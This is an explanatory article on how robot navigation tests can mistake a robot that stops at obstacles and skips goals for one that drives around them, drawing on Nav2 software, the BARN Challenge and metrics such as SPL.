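# Goal skipping and obstacle avoidance in robot navigation tests: how one can pass for the other

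## Avoiding an obstacle, stopping at it, and skipping the goal behind it

Mobile robots in warehouses, hospitals and farms often work through a list of places to visit, called goals. Obstacle avoidance is the ability to reach a goal without a collision when something stands in the way. A robot that lacks this ability can still get to the end of the list without a collision if its program allows it to skip a goal and drive to the next one. If a test counts only collisions or finished missions, such a robot can appear to be able to avoid obstacles.

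Suppose the list has ten goals on a flat floor with fixed obstacles. Seven are clear goals, which the robot can reach in a straight line. Two are detour goals, where an object blocks the straight line but another route exists, such as when a pallet blocks one aisle and the next aisle is open. The tenth is an enclosed goal, with walls on every side, so the robot can't reach it. Assume that each goal stays the same type wherever the robot starts.

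Robot A steers around obstacles. Robot B can only drive straight, stop when something blocks its path, and go to the next goal. The two behave alike on the seven unobstructed goals. At the pallet, A turns into the open aisle and reaches the goal, while B stops half a metre short and moves on to the next one. At the enclosed goal, A searches for a route, finds none and moves on, while B drives up to the wall, stops and moves on. Neither robot touches anything and both get to the end of the list, but A has reached nine goals and B seven.

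At the pallet, A performs obstacle avoidance in the strict sense, reaching a goal without contact by going around an object that blocks the direct way. B stops, which means it halts before an obstacle, or on contact with it, without finding a way around. B's next action, goal skipping, concerns the list more than the pallet, since B drops a goal it has not reached and moves on to another.

Skipping a goal is not a fault in itself. A also skips the enclosed goal, and a robot that couldn't do so would stay stuck at the wall. B skips three goals, one of them correctly. The problem is that B both stops at obstacles and skips goals. If it stopped at the pallet and stayed there, it would never finish its list, and anyone who came to look would see why. Because it also skips, the mission ends normally, and no one notices the stop unless they check which goals the robot reached.

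### What the industry calls avoidance

By some definitions, robot B avoids obstacles. ASTM's *Standard Terminology for Robotics, Automation, and Autonomous Systems* (2023) defines obstacle avoidance as "autonomously avoiding impact with obstacles" and gives two examples, stopping and driving around. ASTM's older *Standard Guide for A-UGV Capabilities* (2020), a checklist for describing driverless industrial vehicles, is more exact. Under "Obstacle Avoidance" it has separate entries for a vehicle that can stop when something obstructs its path, one that can navigate around static obstacles, and one that can navigate around moving obstacles. It lists taking a different aisle under goal navigation. A reader can tell A from B by the entries, but not from a data sheet that gives only the heading, because a vehicle that merely stops also belongs under that heading.

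Other sources distinguish obstacle avoidance from collision avoidance. In an interview on the blog of the equipment maker Zebra, one speaker says that autonomous mobile robots perform "obstacle avoidance" because they move around an obstacle and complete the task. The speaker says that guided vehicles, which follow wires or tape in the floor, can perform only "collision avoidance". Stopping in front of a pallet may therefore count as obstacle avoidance in a standard but only as collision avoidance by the speaker's definition.

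Counting a stop as a success often makes sense. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*, by Xiao, Xu and colleagues, describes the 2025 round of the BARN Challenge, a contest in driving through dense obstacle courses. On the static courses, a robot had to get through to succeed. It then entered an arena of small robots moving at random, where the organisers took 5% off its time if it clearly avoided them by stopping, reversing or going around. Counting a stop as avoidance is reasonable when the obstacle will soon drive away, unlike a pallet.

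*Safety* (2025), a test procedure for farm robots from the British project Agri-Robotics Regulatory Network (ARRNet), prescribes one set of trials for stopping and another in which the robot tries to go around the obstacle. But its clearance criterion accepts 300 millimetres of either stopping distance or sideways deviation, so a robot that always stops in time meets it. The procedure also has testers record whether the robot stopped or deviated in each trial, which would be enough to distinguish a robot that stops from one that goes around.

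### The parts of a navigating robot

ISO's *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2024) defines navigation as a process that includes path planning, localization (working out where the robot is), mapping, and providing the direction of travel. Many robots use separate software for these jobs. *Navigation Concepts*, from the documentation for the open-source navigation system Nav2, describes a typical arrangement.

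Sensors such as laser scanners, sonar and depth cameras detect the robot's surroundings, and their readings are used to build a map. In Nav2 the map is a grid in which each cell is marked as unknown, free, occupied, or penalized because it is near an obstacle. A planner searches this grid for a path from the robot's current position to the goal. A controller turns the path into motion, checking the nearby part of the map as the robot moves. If the robot gets stuck, recovery behaviours may make it back up, turn on the spot, or clear the map in case sensor errors have added obstacles that do not exist. A higher-level program sends the goals one at a time and determines what happens after a failure. In Nav2's *Waypoint Follower*, one setting controls whether the robot then ends the mission or continues to the next point.

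A robot can go around an obstacle because its planner draws a route through the next aisle or because its controller swerves past a box. B can do neither. It plans a straight line, and its controller can only follow that line or stop. Its sensors may still be excellent. ISO's standard has separate clauses for testing obstacle detection and obstacle avoidance, and B could do well on detection. To keep from hitting a pallet, a robot needs sensors, brakes and a rule that connects them, but not a route around the pallet.

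Some robots use a policy instead of the planner and controller. A policy is a rule, often a trained neural network, that determines the robot's actions from what it senses. To train the network, engineers let the robot act, usually in simulation, and give it a numerical reward for results they want. A training program then adjusts the network so that actions leading to reward become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Navigation of Mobile Robot with LiDAR* (2021) describes a small example. The simulated robot has a laser scanner that measures distances at 24 points around it, and it also receives its heading and its distance from the goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, and a new goal then appears at a random place. Such a network may have no identifiable planner, so an evaluator can't tell from its structure whether the trained robot will go around obstacles or stop in front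 of them.

### Two senses of "unreachable"

When B gives up at the pallet, its log may well record the goal as unreachable. "Unreachable" can mean that no route exists, as with the enclosed goal, or that a route exists but the robot's controller cannot find or follow it, as with the detour goals for robots like B.

Planning theory makes the difference exact. A configuration is the set of numbers that fixes where a robot is, which for a wheeled robot on a floor means two coordinates and a heading. Call the set of all configurations in which the robot touches nothing its free space. As Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025), in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility*, explain, a path from a start *s* to a goal *g* requires that both lie in the same connected region of free space. The three kinds of goal then come out as follows:

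- **Clear goal:** the straight segment from *s* to *g* stays inside free space.
- **Detour goal:** the segment leaves free space, but *s* and *g* lie in the same connected region.
- **Enclosed goal:** *s* and *g* lie in different regions.

*Towards Kinematic Actionable Infeasibility Detection in Motion Planning* (Rath, Jindal and Thomas, 2026) uses a consequence of this. If no path exists from *s* to *g*, the straight line between them must hit an obstacle, so the paper's algorithm begins its search for the enclosing boundary at that hit. Robot B's program uses the converse, treating a hit on the straight line as proof that no path exists. That conclusion is false for every detour goal.

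Proving that a goal is unreachable takes work. A complete planner either returns a path or establishes that there is none, but the planners that engineers typically use for robots with many joints are not complete. They sample configurations, and where no path exists they can run until a time limit stops them. Thomas and colleagues point out that a timeout does not guarantee that the goal is out of reach. Rath and colleagues took seconds to prove that no path existed for robots with four degrees of freedom (roughly, four joints) and under four minutes for robots with five. A wheeled robot is an easier case because its configuration is only three numbers, so a search over a fine enough grid can determine whether a path exists on the map. If the map contains a phantom obstacle, however, the search can find no path to a goal that the robot could reach in the building.

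A robot may also fail to reach its goal even though the planner found a route. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 208 runs in which a household robot stopped before reaching its goal. Logs were available for 177 of these runs, and in all of them the planned path ended close enough to the goal to count, so the robot failed while following the path. In 108 of the 208 runs, the task involved an object on a table, and the table seems to have blocked the robot because the program had not listed it as something to avoid. Another 56 runs ended with the robot within five centimetres of the obstacle that the task was about, and in 49 of those the robot was touching it.

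Developers have practical reasons to distinguish the two senses. In a forum thread about Nav2's failure reports, *Error codes in NavigateToPose/NavigateThroughPoses*, one participant writes that it would be enough to know whether the planner failed because there is no path or the controller failed because the robot is stuck. A planner can be run again with a better map, and a stuck robot can back up. Robot B's program has only one kind of failure, a blocked line, and always handles it as though no route existed.

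### What a clean record stands for

An evaluator who wants to know whether a robot can get around obstacles will often measure something easier, such as the number of collisions or the share of missions that finished. These measures are proxies, and they work only as long as they correlate with the ability to get around obstacles. A low collision count is not good evidence of that ability if the robot has some other way of not colliding.

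The extreme case is a robot that never moves. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) distinguish safety, meaning that bad events such as collisions never happen, from liveness, meaning that good events such as reaching the goal eventually do. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, call a motionless robot "technically safe, but neither live nor useful". Liveness is harder to define precisely, partly because, as Mitsch and colleagues note, a robot among obstacles sometimes has to move away from its goal to reach it, a manoeuvre that B lacks.

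Evaluators can guard against the motionless robot fairly easily. In its success rates, the household benchmark counts a run as a failure if the robot's program never moves it, instead of excluding the run. Robot B is harder to notice because it moves all day and reaches most of its goals.

No published experiment seems to have sent a robot like B through a mission to test whether evaluators would mistake it for a robot like A. Nav2's documentation describes robots that continue past a goal they could not reach, and ASTM's glossary counts a stop as avoidance. The claim that evaluators can mistake skipping for avoidance is an inference from these documented mechanisms, which A and B illustrate.

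How much the mistake matters depends on what a navigation test is supposed to show, and there are three views on this. One is that outcome scores are enough. On this view, it doesn't matter how the robot does its work as long as it does it and hits nothing, and B will lose points for the goals it missed if the score requires arrival, as the BARN Challenge's does.

Another view is that evaluators must infer capability, meaning what a robot can reliably do when the task requires it, from the pattern of results across tests. A single mission may include few goals that require a detour, or none. If a robot reaches its goal whenever the straight path is clear and fails whenever something blocks it, a total score would not show that pattern.

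The most demanding view requires examining the mechanism itself: the planner, the controller and the program that manages the goals, or the inside of a trained policy. Mitsch and colleagues give a reason for this view, which is that tests establish correct behaviour only in the scenarios tested, and without a proof of liveness nothing guarantees that the robot will reach its goal in any others.

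## How robots come to skip goals

In programmed robots like B, the rule for dropping goals and the inability to take a detour come from separate pieces of software, but in trained robots a single learned estimate can produce both.

### Nav2's waypoint follower

Nav2 runs on ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, an open-source framework for robot software. Its waypoint follower takes an ordered list of places to visit, called waypoints. In Nav2's *waypoint_follower.cpp* (2019), the follower sends one waypoint at a time to the program that drives the robot and, by default, checks the result 20 times a second. If the robot arrives, the follower runs any task the user has attached, such as taking a photograph, and sends the next waypoint. If the attempt fails, the follower adds the waypoint to a list of missed waypoints, with its number, coordinates, error code and error message.

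The `stop_on_failure` setting determines what happens next. If it is true, the default, the follower ends the mission and returns an error. If it is false, the follower logs that it is moving to the next waypoint and does so.

With the setting off, a mission that runs to the end of its list gets the status "succeeded", however many waypoints the robot missed. On the list of ten goals, the logs for A and B would both end with the line "Completed all 10 waypoints requested", although A missed one waypoint and B missed three. An evaluator can tell the two robots apart from the list of missed waypoints in the full result, but not from the status alone.

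The list of missed waypoints includes some that the robot reached but where the attached task failed, and it can omit others that the robot never tried to reach. If the user gives the waypoints as GPS coordinates, the follower first converts them to positions on the robot's map. When a conversion fails and `stop_on_failure` is off, the follower discards that waypoint before the robot moves and never lists it as missed.

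The follower stops on failure by default, so a user has to choose skipping, though the sample configuration in Nav2's documentation has the stop setting switched off. Nav2's README for the package describes the follower as an example application that is just about sufficient for commercial use where a central dispatcher gives each robot one unit of work at a time. Such a dispatcher could read the list of missed waypoints and send a robot back. *Waypoint Navigation*, by the robot maker PAL Robotics, describes the follower as trying each waypoint once and possibly skipping it on failure. It contrasts this with more flexible programs that can also wait and retry, or abandon the mission.

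Nav2 can also drop a goal before the robot sets out for it. A component described in Nav2's *RemoveInCollisionGoals* checks each goal's location on the map and deletes the goal if that location is occupied, so that the robot doesn't wait indefinitely for it to clear. The component doesn't check the route to the goal, so it would delete a goal underneath the pallet but keep one behind it.

### A planner that only drives straight

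A Nav2 robot with the usual planners is robot A, not robot B, even with `stop_on_failure` switched off, because those planners find routes around obstacles. Nav2's *Navfn Planner* describes one that searches a map of weighted cells with Dijkstra's algorithm or A*, two standard methods for finding the path with the lowest total weight. Nav2 also has controllers that can swerve, such as the one in *Model Predictive Path Integral Controller*, which follows a path while avoiding collisions.

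B needs a planner that only draws a straight line, such as the carrot planner in the first version of ROS. In *carrot_planner.cpp* (Marder-Eppstein and Chitta, 2008), the planner checks whether the robot's outline would fit at the goal. If so, it returns a plan with two points, the start and the goal. If not, it moves the end point back towards the robot by a hundredth of the distance and checks again, until it finds a free spot. It never checks the line between the two points, so a pallet or wall halfway along has no effect on the plan.

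Users have run into this. In *Global planner passes through the wall*, heng (2015) reported planned paths that went straight through a wall. heng fixed this by deleting the line that selected the carrot planner, which restored the default. In *carrot planner is simple, but can't make a robot move a goal*, Ken_in_JAPAN (2014) worked out from the code that the robot would stop in front of an obstacle. Someone replied that the planner is "intentionally stupid like this" and that anyone who wants obstacle avoidance should use a different one.

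Some people want a robot like B. In *Have turtlebot run in linear paths, using the navigation stack* (2020), the user Fredzibob asked how to make a robot drive only in straight lines, without avoiding obstacles, and preferably stop if it met one. Steve Macenski, who built the waypoint follower, answered that no setting turned obstacle avoidance off. Another user suggested the carrot planner, and Fredzibob reported that it worked, apart from a lot of uncontrolled spinning.

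The carrot planner also moves the end point of the plan to a nearby free point when something is standing on the goal. DaveH (2021), in *Setting a goal point where is an obstacle*, wanted this behaviour, and one answer recommended the carrot planner for it. If the controller then checks for arrival at the end of the plan, the log will show the goal as reached even though the robot stopped short of the place on the list. The goal will be counted as a success, although this is neither skipping nor avoidance.

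A developer could assemble the same behaviour in Nav2. The tutorial *Writing a New Planner Plugin* builds a planner that places points every ten centimetres along a straight line without checking the map for obstacles, and shows how to replace the usual planner with it by editing a few lines of a configuration file. According to the configuration guide, one of Nav2's controllers projects the robot's outline forward along its current motion, by default for up to one second, and stops the robot if it predicts a collision. Combining this planner and controller with the waypoint follower, with `stop_on_failure` switched off, should produce robot B. The following table is inferred from how the parts behave, not from published runs, and assumes that the robot reaches the pallet before the enclosed goal.

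| Planner | `stop_on_failure` | At the pallet | End of the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a route | On | Goes around | Fails at the enclosed goal |
| Searches for a route | Off | Goes around | "Succeeded", one goal missed (robot A) |
| Straight line only | On | Stops | Fails at the pallet |
| Straight line only | Off | Stops, then moves on | "Succeeded", three goals missed (robot B) |

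Turning the setting off hides the straight-line robot's weakness, but it is useful because a robot can then continue to the later goals when one aisle is blocked.

Before a robot can skip a blocked goal, something also has to end its attempt to reach it. According to the ROS wiki, the older ROS navigation program eventually either reaches its goal or signals failure, provided nothing in the surroundings moves. Some users add a time limit. In *navigate to NEAREST goal pos (if goal pos is blocked)*, RoboRos (2018) posted a script for the older system that gives the robot 60 seconds and then cancels the goal. The script has only one goal, but if it were run over a list, the robot would skip every goal it didn't reach in time. Robot A could skip goals this way too. At half a metre per second, A covers 30 metres in a minute, so it would skip any goal that required a 40-metre detour, even if it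 was making its way there without trouble.

### Skipping as a remedy for collisions

People can also add skipping to a system in response to collisions. Open-RMF is open-source software for coordinating fleets of robots. In *How to skip waypoints with obstacles*, a forum question about using Open-RMF with Nav2, the user miharaka wrote that robots collide if there is an obstacle at a waypoint. The user asked whether the system could clear the destination when this happens and send the robot to the next waypoint instead.

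The respondent disputed the first part, writing that a robot using Nav2 with a laser scanner should detect the obstacle and stop nearby. After the robot stops, Open-RMF keeps sending the same destination because it does not receive the scanner's readings and registers only that the robot has not arrived. The respondent suggested an add-on that detects obstacles.

It is unclear from the thread whether miharaka ever got the robots to skip goals. If the robots did skip goals and the collisions stopped, the collision rate would have improved even though the robots were no better at getting past an obstacle. Someone comparing the figures from before and after could easily credit better avoidance. This is an inference, but the request shows how a team could arrive at robot B by fixing a real problem, without intending to disguise anything.

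### Agents that weigh goals by their chance of reaching them

The programmed robot drives up to the pallet before its software cancels the goal, but a learning agent can skip a goal without trying to reach it. This behavior appears in research on exploration, where an agent picks its own goals during training to see as much of its surroundings as possible.

Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, give each candidate goal a score that combines two considerations, how well the agent can reach the goal and how rarely it has been there. For the first they use a value *V*(*s*, *g*), where *s* is the agent's current state and *g* the goal. Let *T* be the number of steps until the agent arrives, infinite if it never does, and let γ be a discount factor slightly below 1. If a run ends on arrival, then

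*V*(*s*, *g*) = E[γ^*T*],

where E stands for the average over many runs under the agent's current policy, and a run that never arrives contributes zero. The score is *V*(*s*, *g*) divided by the number of earlier visits to *g*, and the agent heads for the candidate with the highest score.

The paper uses γ = 0.99. A clear goal 50 steps away, which the agent always reaches, then has a value of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. If the agent usually gets stuck at the pallet but gets past it by accident in 2% of runs, taking 100 steps, the goal behind the pallet has a value of 0.02 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The agent will prefer the clear goal until it has visited that goal about 83 times as often as the one behind the pallet.

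Yang and colleagues prove that their score rules out unreachable goals. The theorem applies when every policy in a class has exactly zero probability of ever reaching *g* from *s*. *V*(*s*, *g*) is then zero for every policy in the class, and so is the score, no matter how rarely the agent has visited *g*. The enclosed goal meets this condition for any class, since no policy can drive the robot through a wall. The detour goal does not meet it if the class contains even one policy that sometimes gets around the pallet. According to the paper, the score down-weights goals that have a small positive probability of being reached, but does not reject them.

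In practice, an agent whose current policy never gets around the pallet has a value of exactly zero for the goal behind it, the same as for the enclosed goal. The theorem does not apply, because another policy in the class could reach that goal, but the agent scores goals by its current policy. Like B's blocked line, the zero shows that this agent does not reach the goal, but not whether anything could.

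Distance and failure both lower the value, so a low value alone doesn't show that the agent is bad at detours. If the agent completes a 300-step detour every time, the value is still only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, less than a tenth of the value of the clear goal.

With this method, the agent can also drop a goal midway. At each step it compares the goal's current value with the value when it chose the goal, and if the value has fallen, it picks another goal. With exact values and predictable surroundings, this never happens on the way to a reachable goal. Even a detour that first leads away from the goal raises the value, because the value depends on the steps remaining along the route, not the straight-line distance. With learned values, a fall means either that the goal is out of reach from the agent's current position or that the earlier estimate was too high. An agent that had overrated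 a goal behind a pallet would probably drop it after getting stuck, much as B does.

But this kind of scoring need not produce robots like B. Dividing by the number of visits sends the agent back towards places it has neglected, so it gets more practice at them. Agents trained with the method covered nearly all of the space in the simulated continuous-control tasks, which included mazes with corridors and dead ends, so they did learn to get around walls. In two grid worlds where the researchers knew exactly which goals were unreachable, agents chose those goals about an eighth as often when the scoring included reachability as when it used novelty alone.

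One limitation favours skipping, because the agent picks its goals from places it has already been and so can't choose a spot behind a pallet it has never got past. The paper reports how widely and evenly the agents explored, but not how often they touched anything. It also doesn't show whether an agent of this kind would skip detour goals on a list set by someone else, and avoid collisions by doing so.

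### Rejecting targets before acting on them

Some agents plan with a learned model that generates intermediate targets, which are sometimes impossible. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) train a separate network, the evaluator, to filter out the impossible ones.

Their definition sets a time limit, τ. A target is τ-feasible from a given state under a given policy if the probability of reaching it within τ steps is greater than zero, and τ-infeasible otherwise. An impossible target describes either a situation that cannot exist, such as a picture of the game world with no agent in it, or a real situation that the agent can't reach from its current state. In the test game, for example, an agent that has picked up a sword can never put it down, so it can no longer reach any situation without the sword.

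The evaluator estimates how likely the agent is to reach a target after one step, two steps and so on. When planning, the agent can then reject targets it is unlikely to reach within the limit. It then proposes new targets or explores more at random. In the experiments, the evaluator reduced the number of plans built on impossible targets, and the agents did better on unfamiliar versions of their tasks.

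By this definition, the goal behind the pallet can be infeasible even if it is not enclosed. Feasibility depends on the state, the policy and the target together, so the goal is infeasible for a policy that only drives straight. It is also infeasible for a capable policy if the detour takes 40 steps and the limit is 16. The evaluator can be wrong too. Zhao and colleagues list a case in which an agent mistakes a reachable target for an infeasible one and turns to riskier alternatives. They also point out that an evaluator trained on short runs is poorly informed about distant targets, which here include any goal that takes a long detour to reach.

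Here, though, the agent usually rejects a stepping stone rather than the destination. Discarding a bad stepping stone can help a robot find its way around an obstacle. This becomes goal skipping, as in robot B, only if a designer applies the same filter to the list of goals the robot was sent to reach.

### Following a chain of images

Some robots navigate by stored images instead of a map of obstacles. In a typical design, someone first drives the robot along the route while it stores camera images at intervals. Later, a trained network compares the current view with the stored images and estimates how far the robot is from the place each one shows. The robot treats the closest image as its present position and the next one in the sequence as its subgoal. When a later image becomes the closest, the subgoal advances to the image after it.

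Under this rule, the robot doesn't have to reach an image before moving on to the next. Suppose a crate now stands where image 6 was taken. The robot's view matches image 5 best, so it aims for image 6. If its policy steers around the crate, the view will soon match image 7 best and the subgoal will become image 8. The robot has then skipped image 6 and avoided an obstacle in the same manoeuvre. If the policy can only drive straight and stop, the view still matches image 5 best, and the robot stays where it is.

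A robot stuck at the crate could still move up the chain by mistake, for example in a corridor where one stretch looks much like another and the network matches the view to image 7. It would then aim for image 8, but that image lies beyond the same crate, so the robot would have no better way forward than before. B gets moving again after a skip because the next goal on its list may lie in a different direction. Skipping a blocked image therefore seems less likely than skipping a waypoint to hide the fact that the robot made no detour. These points are inferred from the rule, not taken from a reported experiment.

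Nav2 has a loosely similar rule for robots that use a map. According to Nav2's *Navigate Through Poses*, when the software plans through several goals at once, it removes the next goal from the list as soon as the robot comes within a set distance, given as half a metre. By that description, Nav2 would count a goal 40 centimetres away as passed even if a thin partition stood between it and the robot.

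### When skipping leads to few collisions

Skipping goals can keep the collision count low only if the robot stops reliably. In *RegulatedPurePursuitController detected a collision ahead but robot doesn't stop*, an early user of a Nav2 controller meant to stop before a predicted collision reported that it had not done so. The obstacle appeared on the robot's map and the projected path ended at it, but the robot drove on at constant speed until it hit the obstacle. Skipping would not have helped, because the collision happened before the robot could skip anything. Nav2 also offers a collision monitor, which its documentation describes as an independent safety program that filters the robot's speed commands. If such a monitor works, even a robot with a very poor planner may rarely touch anything.

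Giving up early on a blocked goal also reduces the expected number of contacts, because the robot approaches the obstacle fewer times. If *m* goals are blocked, the robot drives at each one *r* times, and each approach ends in contact with probability *q*, the expected number of contacts is *m* × *r* × *q*. For B, with three blocked goals, one approach to each and a 1% chance of contact, this is 0.03 per mission. Nav2's program for several goals retries the whole task six times before it reports failure, and between retries it may turn the robot on the spot or back it up by 30 centimetres. If every retry meant another approach, the figure would be 0.21, not counting contacts during the recovery moves. A dispatcher that resends the same destination without limit, as in the Open-RMF thread, would raise it further.

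Dropping goals in advance brings *r* to zero. When software deletes an occupied goal from the list, or a learned score keeps the robot from choosing it, the robot never approaches it and so can't hit the obstacle. Its collision record at those goals would be perfect even if its brakes didn't work.

After a skip, the robot needs a safe way to continue from wherever it stopped. The ten-goal example assumed that if the way to a goal is clear from one starting point, it is clear from all of them, which real buildings don't guarantee. B sets off for its next goal from in front of the pallet instead of from the goal behind it, so a line that would have been clear for A may be blocked for B. On an open floor this makes little difference. In a building with narrow aisles, one skip can lead to several more, each with another approach to an obstacle unless the software drops the goal first. Stopping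 also protects a robot only from stationary objects. A forklift can still drive into a stopped robot, and a test that counts every contact will include that one.

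## The view that outcome scores are enough

Someone who buys a delivery robot wants to know how often it will arrive and how often it will hit something. People who think outcome scores are enough believe a navigation test should measure those two things and leave the rest to the robot's designers.

Researchers often give outcome scores priority. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports seven measures for robots that drive among pedestrians, but emphasises the success rate and the collision rate because both are critical for safe deployment. These two rates are also easy to collect, since an evaluator only needs to know where the robot ended up and whether it touched anything. They apply to any design, so an evaluator can compare a hand-written planner with a neural network without understanding how either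 works.

Outcome scores also work well for the enclosed goal. No robot can reach it, so A and B lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. An evaluator who instead checked the software and marked robots down for having a rule that drops goals would mark A down for correctly dropping a goal it couldn't reach.

### A contest run on outcomes

In the BARN Challenge, each team writes the navigation software for the same model of wheeled robot, which has a laser scanner and a top speed of two metres per second. The robot has to drive from a given start through a dense field of obstacles to a given goal, without a collision and without human help. For each simulated course *i*, Xiao and colleagues compute the score

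*s*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ × OTᵢ / clip(ATᵢ, 2OTᵢ, 8OTᵢ).

*S*ᵢ is 1 if the robot reaches the goal without a collision and 0 otherwise. ATᵢ is the time the robot took, and OTᵢ is the time it would need for the shortest route at top speed. The clip function sets any time below 2OTᵢ to 2OTᵢ and any time above 8OTᵢ to 8OTᵢ. If the shortest route is 10 metres long, OTᵢ is 5 seconds. A failed run then scores 0, while a successful run scores 0.5 if it takes 10 seconds or less, 0.25 if it takes 20 seconds, and 0.125 if it takes 40 seconds or more.

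Robot B would do badly in this contest. Every course has a route to the goal, and there is only one goal, so B can't make up for a blocked line by driving to another goal. It would score only on courses with a clear straight line from start to goal.

The leaderboard in the BARN Challenge's *ICRA 2026 BARN Challenge* (2026) puts entries from five years on one scale. In 2026, 17 teams entered the simulation round, and the organisers obtained scores for 12 of them, from ten runs on each of 50 courses that the teams had not seen. IN2BOT, a team from the Beijing Institute of Technology, had the best score, 0.4975. Since no run can earn more than 0.5, at most two of its 500 runs can have failed. IN2BOT used no machine learning, while the winner of the 2024 contest, which scored 0.4762, used a neural network trained on demonstrations. The organisers could rank the two without comparing their designs.

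The physical finals took place in Vienna in June 2026, on three courses that the organisers built from cardboard boxes, with a few centimetres of clearance around the robot. IN2BOT succeeded in seven of its nine counted trials, EW-Glab in five, Team Robo in three, and UFAM + INDT in none. In simulation, UFAM + INDT had scored 0.4814, which requires success in at least 96% of runs. Each team had one attempt at each course before it could tune its software there, and only one of the 12 attempts succeeded. A defender of outcome scores can accept these results and conclude that evaluators should test robots under the conditions in which people will use them.

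The results also don't show why a robot failed. EW-Glab failed every trial on the third course, but wireless interference kept the team from connecting to its robot for most of the session. The cause matters to someone who wants to know whether the robot can get around obstacles, though a customer waiting for a parcel may not care whether the robot hit a box, got stuck or lost its connection.

The physical courses don't test every kind of detour either. In 2025, one of them had several routes through it. Robots that took one route saw a dead end and recorded it on their maps, while robots that took another missed it and could later get stuck there. Xiao and colleagues considered this unfair and planned to allow only one route in future. A robot that succeeds on a single-route course has got through a narrow, winding passage, which B could not do, but it has not had to choose another aisle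 because the first was blocked.

### What the measures count

Most navigation tests use a few standard measures. A trial is one attempt to reach one goal, and *N* is the number of trials.

- Success rate = *R*/*N*, where *R* is the number of trials in which the robot reaches the goal.
- Collision rate = *C*/*N*, where *C* is the number of trials with at least one contact.
- Timeout rate = *T*/*N*, where *T* is the number of trials in which time runs out before the robot reaches the goal.
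- Collision-free success rate = *F*/*N*, where *F* is the number of trials in which the robot reaches the goal and touches nothing.

Yao and colleagues use the rates of arrival, collision and timeout, which add up to 100% because every run in their tests ends in one of the three. A skipped goal doesn't fit any of these exactly, since the robot gives up before its time runs out. It counts as a timeout only if the evaluator decides to treat it as one.

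Some researchers use "success rate" for the collision-free version. In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a run succeeds only if the robot reaches the goal without a collision or a timeout. The two rates are equal if a collision ends the trial. If the robot may continue after a collision and the evaluator publishes only *R* and *C*, *F* could be anything from *R* − *C* (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of *R* and *N* − *C*. For example, if the robot reaches the goal in 80 of 100 trials and 20 trials include a collision, between 60 and 80 of the arrivals were collision-free.

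Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a contact. In the 2025 BARN finals, a robot could graze a box and still succeed, as long as the box didn't move.

The definition of arrival matters more for robots that stop at obstacles. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), which covers robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, gives three metres from the goal as the typical threshold. Suppose B stops half a metre in front of the pallet and the goal is two metres further on. B counts as having arrived if the evaluator measures in a straight line. The survey also defines an oracle success rate, which uses straight-line distance and counts a run as a success if the robot comes within the threshold at any moment. By that measure, B would succeed even if it then drove away.

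*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends rules that prevent this. Evaluators should measure the distance to the goal along the shortest available route, because a robot may be close in a straight line but on the wrong side of a wall. By default, the robot must be within twice its own width of the goal. It must also signal that it has finished, and the evaluator judges its position at that moment. If it never signals, the trial is a failure.

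The same paper introduced success weighted by path length, or SPL, which combines arrival with the length of the route. Let *S*ᵢ be 1 if the robot succeeds in trial *i* and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ the length of the shortest route to the goal, and *p*ᵢ the distance the robot actually drove. Then

SPL = (1/*N*) × Σ *S*ᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ).

The fraction is the robot's path efficiency, which is 1 for the shortest route and 0.5 for a route twice as long. A failed trial adds zero to the sum. Anderson and colleagues wanted a single summary measure for comparing robots, and the 2026 survey still calls SPL a key metric.

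SPL also equals the success rate multiplied by the average path efficiency over successful trials. A robot that reaches half its goals by the shortest route therefore scores 0.5, and so does one that reaches all of them by routes twice as long as necessary. The first robot could be skipping every detour goal, so a reader needs the success rate as well. Contacts don't affect SPL unless the evaluator counts a trial with a contact as a failure. Anderson and colleagues list contacts among the auxiliary measures that researchers can report alongside SPL.

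*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists other weaknesses. SPL doesn't count turning on the spot, so the uncontrolled spinning that Fredzibob saw with the carrot planner would not lower the score. SPL also depends on route length. Half a metre of wandering lowers path efficiency to 0.67 on a one-metre route but only to 0.98 on a 20-metre route, so it isn't fair to compare the SPL of robots tested on sets of routes with very different lengths.

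### Scoring the ten-goal mission

Suppose A and B drive the shortest route to each of the seven clear goals, and A's path efficiency is 0.8 on both detours. With each goal counted as a trial, the standard measures are as follows.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0 | 0 |
| End of the list reached | Yes | Yes |
| Average path efficiency over reached goals | 0.956 | 1.0 |
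| Success rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| SPL | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Detour goals reached | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Skipped goals that were reachable | 0 of 1 | 2 of 3 |

The collision rate and the completed list don't distinguish the robots, and the average over reached goals is higher for B. A's efficiencies add up to 7 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 8.6, which gives 0.956 over nine reached goals. B drove only the easy routes, so its average is 1.0. When the evaluator divides by all ten goals instead, A scores 0.86 and B scores 0.70.

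The best argument for the outcome view is that an evaluator who scores every goal can detect the skipping without knowing anything about B's planner or its `stop_on_failure` setting.

SPL separates the robots less well if A is inefficient everywhere. If A reached nine goals at an average efficiency of 0.78, its SPL would also be about 0.70, although its success rate would still be 0.90. The evaluator also has to use the shortest available route for ℓᵢ. Suppose a detour goal is ten metres away in a straight line, the shortest route is 16 metres and A drives 20. A's efficiency is then 0.8, but using the straight-line distance would give 0.5 and penalise A for the obstacle.

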